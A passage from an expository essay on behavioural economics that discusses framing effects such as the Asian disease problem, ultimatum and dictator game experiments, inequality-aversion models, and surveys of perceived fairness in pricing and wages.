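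The two-stage game is also a problem for Allais's defenders. A taste for certainty may justify taking a sure $30, but players who choose the $30 in this game still have a three-in-four chance of winning nothing. Tversky and Kahneman called the result a pseudocertainty effect. They also considered whether players were trying to avoid regret, since someone who reaches the second stage and loses the gamble knows he could have had $30. The effect was just as strong when they redesigned the problems to make the opportunities for regret equal.

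For this reason, Kahneman claimed that framing effects challenge rationality more deeply than Allais's pattern does. In a framing effect, people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. Kahneman granted that Allais's pattern has "considerable normative appeal", but wrote that choices that shift with the description "cannot be defended as normative". Starmer and Sugden point out that in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he was less generous to Allais. There he found none of the justifications for the pattern very convincing, and reported that Tversky called the theorists who offered them "lawyers for the misguided". Starmer and Sugden consider this unfair to Allais, who used "rational" to describe people whom the public would regard as reasonable and prudent.

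Kahneman's contrast holds whichever side is right about Allais. Someone who takes the sure 3,000 can defend the choice by pointing to the amounts and the probabilities. That defense isn't available to someone who takes the $30 in the two-stage game and the $45 in the equivalent lottery, because both problems offer the same amounts at the same probabilities.

### Six hundred lives

The best-known framing effect comes from a question in the same 1981 article. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it, and were told to treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read how many people would be saved, and another read how many would die.

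| Group | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| 152 students, lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72 per cent chose this) | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is (28 per cent) |
| 155 students, deaths | 400 people will die (22 per cent) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die (78 per cent) |

The programmes are the same in both rows, because if 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, and if all 600 are saved, nobody dies. The sure and risky programmes each save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake in itself. A cautious person may want to be sure of saving someone, and another may think a chance of saving everyone is worth the risk. But a person who prefers one programme when reading about lives saved should also prefer it when reading about deaths.

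Each student saw only one version, so the evidence of inconsistency again comes from comparing groups. The 50-percentage-point gap implies that at least about half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

These choices violate invariance, the requirement that a preference not depend on how the same options are described. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman ranked four principles behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. The easiest is the one that Allais's pattern breaks, which requires people to ignore any circumstance in which their options lead to the same result. Transitivity is next, and dominance and invariance are the hardest. Dominance requires a person to choose an option that is better in some circumstances and worse in none.

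By then many theorists had responded to Allais by dropping the first principle, and some had dropped transitivity. They hoped to keep a theory that was both a reasonable standard and a true description. They could not do the same with invariance. Suppose that a theory assigns each option a value, V, by any formula at all. The majority choices in the disease problem then require that

V(200 live, 400 die) > V(one-third chance that all live, two-thirds chance that all die)

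when the students read about lives saved, and the reverse when they read about deaths. No formula can satisfy both, because the same two values appear each time. Allais's pattern rules out one way of calculating V, but the disease problem rules out every way that depends only on what happens to the 600 people. A theory could fit the choices by treating "200 saved" and "400 die" as different outcomes, but few people would accept it as an account of how one ought to choose. Starmer and Sugden, who defend economists against Kahneman on many other points, agree with him that models of utility maximisation cannot easily accommodate this effect.

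### Why the wording matters

Kahneman attributed framing effects to "the passive acceptance of the formulation given". In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, he explained that people give too much weight to outcomes that are certain. They find the certainty of saving 200 people especially attractive and the certain death of 400 especially hard to accept. Prospect theory describes a similar pattern with money, in which most people are cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss.

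If people automatically converted every description into a standard form, their choices would not depend on the wording. Vision does something similar. Tversky and Kahneman note that a white circle still looks white and round when we see it from a sharp angle in dim light. We have no comparable mechanism for choices. Kahneman pointed out that nobody can see that 137 × 24 and 3,288 are the same number without working it out. But that difficulty hardly explains the disease problem, where the conversion only requires subtracting 200 from 600.

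Doing the subtraction may not help much. On several occasions, Tversky and Kahneman showed people both versions and discussed their answers with them. Many still wanted to play safe when the question was about lives saved and to gamble when it was about deaths, although they also wanted to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compared the effect to a visual illusion, which persists even after you measure the lines. They did not report how many people reacted this way, so the comparison is based on an impression.

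In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman were more lenient, writing that such reversals are not "necessarily irrational". Looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort, so it can be sensible to act on the first description that comes along. This is a good defence of the habit, especially for small decisions, but the resulting preferences are still inconsistent, and few people would want to save a moment's effort when 600 lives are at stake.

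### Whether the two descriptions mean the same

Several critics have argued that the students were responding to a real difference between the two versions. The psychologist David Mandel thought that they might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". People often use numbers this way. For example, a neighbour who is asked for four chairs may say "I have four chairs" even if she owns six. If students read both versions like this, the sure programme in the first version would save 200 people or more. In the second version, it would lead to at least 400 deaths, and so leave 200 survivors or fewer. It would then be consistent to accept the sure programme in the first version and reject it in the second.

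Mandel reported in 2014 that the framing effect vanished when he specified that the numbers were exact and returned when he specified that they were minimums. He also found that most people read the usual wording as a minimum. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had seen the paper before publication and reran the experiment because they considered the criticism new and fundamental. In *"Exactly"* (2013), they reported that the effect persisted when the wording was precise.

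Anton Kühberger had reported in 1995 that the effect also disappeared when he described the sure option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. But this wording removes both the ambiguity and the difference in framing, because it mentions the survivors and the deaths together.

Mandel's reading may explain some of the answers to the disease problem, but it cannot explain the answers to problems about money, because hardly anyone would take "a sure gain of $100" to mean at least $100. Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine that they were $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Of these, 72 per cent chose the sure gain. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Only 36 per cent chose the sure loss, although both groups were choosing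 between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, also psychologists, made a different objection in 2006, arguing that a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions can carry information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. Similarly, an official who says that a programme will save 200 people may be hinting that he recommends it, and a listener who takes the hint is responding to evidence.

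Sher and McKenzie's experiments support their claim about glasses, and the same thing probably happens in much ordinary conversation. But their account is less convincing as a full explanation of the disease problem. A reader who has seen both versions has all the information that either provides, yet many of the people Tversky and Kahneman interviewed still felt drawn to opposite choices.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that the outcome is the same under both descriptions but argues that it can still be rational to value that outcome differently under each. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may prefer obeying the goddess Artemis to abandoning the expedition, and prefer abandoning the expedition to murdering his child, while knowing that obeying Artemis and murdering his child are the same act.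 Each description draws his attention to a real obligation, and he might be less rational if he ignored either.

This is a plausible account of some hard moral choices, but it is difficult to extend to the disease problem. Counting survivors and counting deaths express the same concern for the same 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a description can change how an outcome feels, for example when someone thinks of a loss as something they gave up to get a benefit. In that case the description affects something the chooser cares about. But it would be odd for the chooser's feelings about the word "die" to decide which programme the 600 people get.

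### When inconsistency costs money

The disease problem shows that people's preferences conflict without showing that anyone is worse off as a result. In another problem from 1981, the same mixture of caution and risk-taking leads people to choose something plainly worse. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices, after looking at both:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000;
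- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

Most students (73 per cent) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3 per cent chose that pair. When the researchers added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

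The objections about language don't apply here, because every student saw exact amounts and read about the gains and losses on the same page. The researchers repeated the experiment with amounts one-fiftieth as large, and one participant in ten played for real money. Sixty per cent still chose the worse pair, and 6 per cent chose the better one. At that scale the mistake cost only 20 cents, so an economist could reasonably say that doing the sum was not worth the trouble. But adding up larger amounts is no harder, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people often make related financial decisions one at a time.

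Experts were also susceptible to framing in a medical version of the problem, which Tversky studied with Barbara McNeil and others. Of every 100 lung cancer patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation therapy, all 100 survive the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. Of the people who read these figures as survival rates, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read them as death rates. A fall in the immediate risk of death from 10 per cent to zero evidently impressed people more than a rise in survival from 90 to 100 per cent. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

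### Replications

The disease problem has held up much better than many famous findings in psychology, although the effect is smaller than it first appeared. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 experiments, including the one on framing gains and losses, with 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 people. The difference between the two versions was about 1.13 standard deviations in the original study and 0.60 in the replications. If choices overall divide about evenly, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the groups, compared with 50 in 1981. Across the 13 experiments generally, results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and other countries.

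FORRT, an open-science organisation, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its page on the 1981 article *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists four replications, all successful. Not all of them tested the disease problem, so they support it less than they seem to. One of those that did, by Otterbring and colleagues in 2021, found the effect with both a real disease and an imaginary one.

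The largest of the four, a second project led by Klein, tested a problem about shopping. In the original, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator while also buying a jacket. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68 per cent said they would go. When the prices were swapped, only 29 per cent would, although the trip still saved $5 on a total of $140. Klein's team asked more than 7,000 people a similar question in 2018 and found a smaller gap, 49 per cent against 32.

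### Framing a tax

An example from the economist Thomas Schelling suggests that framing effects persist even when people argue about a real policy and have time to think. He asked his students whether rich families should get a larger tax exemption for their children than poor families, and they found the idea outrageous. He then pointed out that the tax table could just as well start from a family with two children and add a surcharge for childless couples. The students thought this surcharge should be larger for the rich than for the poor.

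Both questions are about the same amount, the difference in tax between a childless couple and a family with two children. The students said in answer to the first question that this difference should not be larger for the rich than for the poor, but in answer to the second that it should. They wanted to favour the poor both times, but no tax table can satisfy both answers.

Kahneman used the example to argue that framing affects decisions outside the laboratory, and he regarded the default option on a form as another kind of frame. The people who draft a tax law cannot avoid framing by choosing a neutral description, because the tax table has to start from some kind of family, and that starting point influences which differences voters consider fair.

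## Self-interest: dividing money with a stranger

Kahneman, a psychologist, thought that research had made its clearest progress on the assumption of selfishness. He wrote that this progress had "come entirely from developments in economics", especially the invention of the ultimatum game. He understated his own contribution, because in 1986 he and two economists, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, published three early experiments on dividing money, one of which introduced a second game that researchers still use. Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude from four decades of such work, in *Social Preferences*, that purely self-interested people are a minority.

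### The ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, gave pairs of people a sum of money to divide. One player, the proposer, makes one final offer of how to divide it, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if not, neither gets anything.

A responder who cares only about his own money accepts any offer above zero, because rejecting it would leave him with nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this makes the smallest offer above zero. If there is $10 to divide and offers go up in steps of 50 cents, he offers 50 cents and keeps $9.50.

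Refusals are better evidence against selfishness than generous offers are. A selfish proposer may still offer more than the minimum if he thinks the responder might not be selfish and might reject a low offer. The responder knows exactly what he will get either way, so if he turns down 50 cents from someone he will never meet, he cares about something besides his own money.

In the original experiment, 21 pairs divided 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 per cent, and a third of the proposers offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Experience had made the proposers slightly greedier, but their offers were still far above what pure self-interest predicts.

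### Three experiments from 1986

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, wanted to study refusals more closely. Most of the German offers had been obviously fair, so responders rarely had much to object to. The researchers asked students at the University of British Columbia to mark every possible offer, from 50 cents to $5 out of $10, as acceptable or unacceptable before they knew what they would be offered. Each student also proposed a division to someone else. The researchers paid 20 randomly chosen pairs and excluded 22 students who had misunderstood the rules.

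| | Psychology students paired with psychology students (43) | Psychology students paired with commerce students (37) | Commerce students paired with psychology students (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $4.76 | $4.47 | $4.21 |
| Offered an equal split | 81% | 78% | 63% |
| Average minimum acceptable offer | $2.59 | $2.24 | $2.00 |
| Would refuse $1.50 | 58% | 59% | 51% |

More than half of the students would rather have had nothing than $1.50 when the other person kept $8.50. The generous offers may therefore have been shrewd. Between 41 and 49 per cent of students would have accepted $1.50, so a proposer who offered it would have made about $3.50 to $4.20 on average, while an equal split would have given him $5 for certain.

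To find out whether people would be fair without the threat of refusal they face in the ultimatum game, the researchers asked 161 psychology students at Cornell to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who could not refuse. The students could either keep $18 and give $2 or split the money evenly. Although nobody could retaliate and the payments were private, 122 of them (76 per cent) split it evenly.

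Economists now call a game in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer a dictator game. The Cornell version probably made people look more generous than they were, because a student who wanted to give $5 had to choose between $2 and $10. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled many later experiments, most of which let people choose any amount. Dictators gave an average of 28 per cent of the money, and 36 per cent gave nothing.

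The Cornell students who had not received money from the first round then faced another choice. They could take $5 and give $5 to someone who had split the $20 evenly, or take $6 and give $6 to someone who had tried to keep $18. The person they didn't choose got nothing. Seventy-four per cent took the $5, giving up a dollar to reward a fair stranger over an unfair one. This included 88 per cent of those who had split evenly themselves and 31 per cent of those who had not.

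In the third experiment, 32 students from Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations made the same choice about members of another class. This time the researchers paid everyone, and 26 of the 32 (81 per cent) gave up the dollar. Economists use the term "costly punishment" for paying to make an unfair person worse off. The Cornell choice combined punishment with reward, so it cannot show which one the students were paying for.

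### A formula for disliking inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people are rational but that some of them dislike unequal outcomes. In the two-person version of the formula that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put forward, someone who receives x while the other person receives y has a utility of

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

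Here a measures how much he dislikes being behind and b how much he dislikes being ahead. Both are zero for a selfish person. Fehr and Schmidt assume a is at least as large as b, and b is at least zero. They also assume b is less than one, since nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce his own lead. They compare the difference between a and b to loss aversion, with the other person's payoff as the reference point.

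Suppose a responder gets an offer of s dollars out of 10, where s is less than 5. If he accepts, he ends up 10 − 2s dollars behind the proposer, and his utility is s − a(10 − 2s). If he refuses, both players get nothing and his utility is zero. He therefore refuses when

s − a(10 − 2s) < 0

which rearranges to

s < 10a / (1 + 2a)

The same formula lets us calculate *a* from the lowest offer *s* that a person will accept: *a* = *s* / (10 − 2*s*). The average minimums from 1986 were $2.00, $2.24 and $2.59, which give *a* values of about 0.33, 0.41 and 0.54. Someone with a value of 0.33 dislikes being a dollar behind about as much as losing 33 cents. If he accepts $2, he is $6 behind, which lowers his utility by as much as the $2 raises it.

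These values describe a person with the average minimum, but students varied widely. Those who would accept $1.50 had a value of 0.21 or less, and no finite value would make someone insist on the full $5. Even so, the 1986 figures look typical. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for a and 0.33 for b.

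The formula predicts dictators' choices less well. A student who keeps $18 of the $20 is $16 ahead, so his utility is 18 − 16b, compared with 10 if he splits the money evenly. The formula predicts that he will split it if b is more than 0.5 and keep the $18 if b is less. If he could choose any amount, it predicts that he would give either half or nothing, except when b is exactly 0.5. But many real dictators give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that a straight-line formula was too simple to account for dictators' choices.

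The main success of the theory that people dislike inequality is explaining why the same people can look fair in one game and selfish in another. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues had nine proposers make competing offers to a single responder. In all four countries they tested, the responder was getting almost all the money after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt showed that people who dislike inequality would behave this way too. No proposer can produce an equal outcome on his own, and one who loses the competition gets nothing and is behind the winner anyway, so he gains by raising his offer. Selfish behaviour in a competitive market is therefore weak evidence that people are selfish. This result also answers Kahneman's complaint about epicycles, because a dislike of inequality explains behaviour in games quite unlike the one it was first used to explain.

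But the formula cannot explain the choice between the fair and unfair students at Cornell. When there are three people, Fehr and Schmidt average the inequality over the other two. Taking $5 leaves a student level with one person and $5 ahead of the other, for a utility of 5 − 2.5b. Taking $6 gives him 6 − 3b, which is higher for any value of b below one. The formula therefore predicts that all the students would take the $6, however much they disliked inequality, but about three-quarters took the $5 because they were responding to what the other students had tried to do.

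Responders also care about intentions. Kahneman noted that people will accept offers from a computer that they would refuse from a person. According to Fehr and Charness, estimates of *a*, the strength of people's dislike of being behind, average 0.27 in dictator games but 0.73 in games where the other player also makes decisions. If this dislike were fixed, the estimates would not vary so much. Other theories, beginning with one by the economist Matthew Rabin in 1993, assume that people want to be kind to those who treat them kindly and to hurt those who don't. These theories are more realistic but much harder to use, because they have to specify what each player believes about the other.

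### Larger sums

Refusing two dollars on principle costs little, so economists wondered whether people would refuse larger sums. Lisa Cameron tested this in 1994 at a university in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, and described the experiment in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*. Every pair in the games for real money first played for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50. In the second round, one group played for that amount again, another for 40,000 rupiah and a third for 200,000, about three times what the average participant spent in a month.

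The average offers in the second round were 40, 45 and 42 per cent, so proposers didn't become less generous as the stakes rose. Responders accepted 69 per cent of offers at the lowest stake and about 90 per cent at the two higher ones, and Cameron concluded that larger sums had made them more willing to accept a given percentage. Only about one responder in ten refused at the highest stake, which is three or four people among 37 pairs, so Kahneman put it too strongly when he said her results "confirmed conclusively" that quite a few people will give up a substantial sum to deny a larger one to an ungenerous stranger.

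Another group played for an imaginary 200,000 rupiah and refused 45 per cent of the offers. This supports economists who distrust hypothetical questions, because people evidently overestimate how often pride would lead them to refuse real money.

In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 40 cents to $410. They designed the experiment to produce many low offers, which earlier studies had lacked. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage, and at the highest stake they refused almost none.

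This contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which someone who refuses less than $2 out of $10 must also refuse less than $82 out of $410. But it doesn't show that people are selfish, because refusing a fifth of the money costs 40 times as much when the total is $400 as when it is $10, and people usually buy less of something when its price rises. The economist Lester Telser had predicted the effect on these grounds. A responder might turn down one cent out of $10 but accept the same share of $10 million, which is $10,000.

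Proposers' offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer might make a fair offer to avoid losing a large sum. Dictators don't face this risk. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that higher stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers. Dictators gave a smaller share when there was more to divide, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Larger sums have a greater effect on punishment, making people much less willing to reject low offers.

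### Other societies

Most players in these experiments were university students. In the late 1990s a team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the ultimatum game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. None of the societies behaved as the selfish model predicts, but they differed far more from one another than groups of students had. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to more than half, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation for their living.

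Willingness to refuse offers varied at least as much. CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States. When offered 10 per cent of the money, 58 per cent of the students accepted, compared with 2 per cent of the farmers. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone who accepts a tenth has an *a* of at most 0.125, so most of the students but almost none of the farmers were nearly selfish as responders.

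Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* reports that most villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of nothing. Yet, as the title suggests, people there were fair to one another even though they seldom punished unfairness. In parts of Papua New Guinea, responders refused even offers of more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules this out, since nobody whose b is less than one would turn down money to avoid being ahead. CORE Econ suggests that the responders may have been reluctant to accept a large gift they would find hard to repay.

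The difference between ultimatum and dictator offers roughly measures how much proposers give because they fear a refusal. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, compared 96 sets of results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games and found that this difference depends on a country's economic development.

### When people give less

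The economist John List posed the most serious challenge to the dictator game in 2007, when he let dictators take money from the other person as well as give it. About seven in ten gave something when they could only give, but only about a third did when they could also take a dollar, and one in ten did when they could take as much as $5.

The extra options should hardly matter to someone who cares how much money a stranger gets. If he would rather give a dollar than nothing, he should still prefer that when he could also take a dollar, and it would be odd for him to like taking best. List's result suggests that many dictators give because the experiment seems to call for it. A dictator may feel that he ought to give a little when giving nothing is the meanest option, but giving nothing already looks decent when he could have taken money.

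Engel's analysis of many experiments found no significant effect from allowing dictators to take money, but Zhang and Ortmann re-examined his data in 2014 and found that this option reduced giving substantially. Describing the game as taking can have the opposite effect when the possible divisions stay the same. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) covers games in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. Across 39 experiments, dictators left the recipient about a quarter of a standard deviation more than they gave in ordinary dictator games. Like the disease problem, this is a framing effect, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed taste for fairness.

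People also give less when they have earned the money, though this may be because they think they deserve it. In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) tested this by having pairs of students prepare letters for mailing and then letting one of them divide what the pair had earned. He proposed that people should be rewarded for what they can control, not for luck. If one student prepares twelve letters and the other eight, at 50 cents each, the fair shares of their $10 are $6 and $4. If both prepare ten, but by luck one earns 75 cents a letter and the other 25, each should get $5.

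According to Fehr and Charness, Konow's results support this principle, and dictators consider what each person earned. Someone who keeps most of the money may therefore be acting on a view of fairness that the experimenter doesn't share. The principle grew out of equity theory, which psychologists and sociologists developed in the 1960s, so Kahneman was wrong to say that all the progress had come from economics.

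Anonymity has turned out to matter less. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues reported that dictators kept more when even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Later research suggested that the elaborate procedure had made some students doubt that the recipient existed, which would have given them less reason to share. Fehr and Charness cite other experiments in which hiding choices from the experimenter had small, statistically insignificant effects.

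### Kindness, appearances or habit

These results have several possible explanations. People who give money away or refuse it may care about others, want to look fair, or be following habits that serve them well in ordinary life.

A wish to look fair fits List's experiment well. It also fits Konow's, in which some dictators seemed to persuade themselves that it was fair to take more than their share. Konow concluded that this self-deception explained a substantial part of their unfair behaviour, but he also treated fairness as a genuine value. The two views are compatible, because people who cared nothing for fairness would have no reason to deceive themselves about it. If hiding choices from the experimenter makes little difference, dictators may often be trying to look fair to themselves.

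According to the argument from habit, players may refuse bad offers because in daily life they rarely deal with someone only once and in secret. In a village or a workplace, anyone who accepts a bad deal invites more of them, so a reputation for refusing is useful. Players may follow the same rule in the laboratory, where refusing no longer brings this benefit. Henrich and his colleagues found that people's behaviour in the games often resembled how they dealt with one another in daily life, as with the refusal of large gifts in Papua New Guinea.

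Habit is a less convincing explanation of why the Cornell students paid to punish someone who had done nothing to them. Players also change their behaviour within a few rounds when they have to compete, so their habits can't be very rigid. Even if the argument is right, it defends the assumption of self-interest but not that of rationality. Someone who refuses $2 because he hasn't noticed that his reputation is not at stake may be selfish, but he is making a mistake that Homo economicus would not make.

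Refusing an offer may also reflect spite rather than kindness. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, show that in their model a person refuses a positive offer only if he is at least somewhat spiteful, meaning he would give up money to reduce the other person's. Moral concerns make him more demanding but cannot make him refuse on their own. This agrees with an earlier experiment in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018), which found no major role for the wish to do what is morally right. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also identified two types of people who refuse low offers but behave differently from each other as dictators, so a refusal alone doesn't show how someone would treat a stranger if he had all the power.

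### How many people are selfish

Because the same choice can have several motives, researchers now give each person a long series of choices and look for a pattern. In the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer's test, people choose repeatedly between an equal division and an unequal one, at different costs to themselves. Someone who pays to help the other person, whether he has more money than them or less, counts as altruistic. Someone who helps when he has more but pays to reduce the other person's money when he has less counts as inequality-averse. The table shows some of the results Fehr and Charness collected. The rows do not add up to 100 per cent because some people fit none of the types.

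| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 students, Austria | 33.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 48.9% |
| 885 people, Denmark | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| 2,794 people, Germany | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 people, United States | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |

Across five student samples, 29 to 58 per cent of people were selfish, compared with 5 to 20 per cent in samples of the general population. Students are unrepresentative, as critics of laboratory experiments often complain, but in this case studying them makes economic man look more realistic than he is.

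The low figures for selfishness depend partly on how the test works. In some of the choices, a person can count as unselfish for giving up only a small amount of money. Fehr and Charness defend this by arguing that everyday life is full of small favours, such as giving directions to a stranger. Other studies sorted people by the overall pattern of their choices and found more who were predominantly selfish, between 15 and 33 per cent in Denmark and Switzerland. The proportions of the other types are even less certain. It is hard to believe that Germans are nearly three times as likely as their Danish neighbours to be averse to inequality, and some of that difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the test.

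## Fairness in markets: the snow shovel and the wage cut

Two strangers dividing $10 in a laboratory have no past dealings, so an equal split is the obvious standard of fairness. Nobody expects a shop and its customers, who do have past dealings, to share the profit on a loaf of bread equally. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler studied what people consider fair in ordinary business. In 1984 and 1985 their interviewers telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver, described something a firm had done, and asked whether it was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair.

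In the best-known question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard the question, 82 per cent called the increase unfair or very unfair. Most economists, by contrast, would expect the increase and see nothing wrong with it, since a higher price reserves the shovels for the people willing to pay most and gives other shops a reason to bring in more.

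People judged wages in the same way. In one scenario, a photocopying shop paid its one employee $9 an hour. Business was satisfactory, but a nearby factory had closed and other shops could now hire reliable workers for $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83 per cent thought it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7, only 27 per cent objected, so people evidently did not think the work itself deserved $9.

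In their other 1986 paper, Kahneman and colleagues asked 191 people in Vancouver how a football team should distribute tickets to a game in great demand. Of these, 68 per cent considered a queue the fairest method, 28 per cent chose a lottery and 4 per cent an auction. Three-quarters ranked the auction least fair. An economist concerned with efficiency would reverse this order, because an auction gives the tickets to the people who will pay most, while a queue wastes time.

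### Usual terms and usual profits

Some answers suggest that respondents were not simply taking their own side, although far more of them were customers, tenants and employees than shopkeepers, landlords or employers. When the wholesale price of lettuce rose by 30 cents a head and a grocer charged 30 cents more, 79 per cent found it acceptable. Seventy-five per cent found it completely fair or acceptable for a landlord whose costs had risen substantially to raise the rent, even though the tenant was on a fixed income and would have to move out.

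Kahneman and colleagues explained these judgements with a principle they called dual entitlement. People judge a deal against a reference transaction, a relevant precedent that is usually the last price, rent or wage. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to those terms, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may therefore pass on an entire loss, but it may not increase its profit by making the other side worse off than before.

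Suppose the hardware store pays $10 for each shovel, so that its usual profit is $5. The table applies the rule to three cases.

| Event | New price | Change for the customer | Change in the shop's profit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm increases demand | $20 | $5 worse off | $5 more | Unfair |
| The wholesale price rises by $5 | $20 | $5 worse off | None | Acceptable |
| The wholesale price falls by $5 | $15 | None | $5 more | Acceptable |

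Customers pay the same extra $5 after the storm as after the wholesale increase, so anyone who cared only about his own money would dislike both equally. The rule also conflicts with economic theory, which treats giving up a possible $5 as equivalent to losing $5. A shop that could sell a shovel for $20 but charges $15 has given up $5. The people in the survey expected the shop to give up that $5 after the storm, but not to absorb a $5 increase in the wholesale price. They were counting gains and losses from a reference point, as people do in prospect theory, but here the reference point applies to a deal between two parties.

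People judge fairness against a reference transaction because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. In Herz and Taubinsky's experiment in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, buyers used to high prices were more likely to consider high prices fair, and employees used to high wages were more likely to consider low wages unfair. People may therefore accept a practice they resented at first once they get used to it.

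The principle is harder to apply when there is more than one possible precedent. In another of the Canadian questions, a popular car was in short supply and a dealer raised his price by $200. 71 per cent objected if he had been charging the list price, but only 42 per cent did if he had been selling at $200 below list price and ended the discount. Presumably some people took the list price as their reference and others the discounted price. This is plausible, but a theorist can explain almost any result by choosing the reference after seeing the answers.

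### When costs fall

Kahneman and his colleagues had begun with the simpler hypothesis that people think a fair price is the seller's cost plus a markup. Many firms set prices this way, and the economist Arthur Okun had observed that suppliers often present themselves as buying on their customers' behalf for a commission. The hypothesis correctly predicts that people will think it fair for a grocer to pass on a higher wholesale price. But it also implies that they will think it unfair if he doesn't lower his price when his costs fall.

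Kahneman and colleagues tested this in Toronto by asking people about a table that sold for $150 and had become $20 cheaper to supply. They asked whether fairness required a lower price and, if so, what price, and collected 975 responses to versions in which the seller was a factory, a carpenter, a wholesaler or a shop. When the saving came from cheaper supplies, between 19 and 34 per cent of people, depending on the seller, wanted the price to fall by the full $20, while between 47 and 63 per cent thought it need not fall at all. They reported that their hypothesis had "turned out to be wrong".

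The researchers' predictions that people would be stricter with middlemen than with producers, and stricter about savings from cheaper supplies than about savings from a more efficient method, did little better. Neither difference appeared when they compared separate groups. But each person was also asked about the other kind of saving, and most of those who named two different prices chose the lower one for the saving from cheaper supplies. The researchers concluded that comparing cases can make people notice a distinction they ignore when judging one case alone, and in later surveys they never asked the same person contrasting questions.

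One of those later questions suggests that people are less sure about gains than about losses. In it, a factory's costs fall by $20 a table but it keeps its price at $200. Of the respondents, 53 per cent found this acceptable and 47 per cent found it unfair. If firms follow these standards, prices should rise quickly when costs rise and fall more slowly when costs fall. In 1986 economists were still disputing whether prices behave this way.

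### Fair firms and cautious firms

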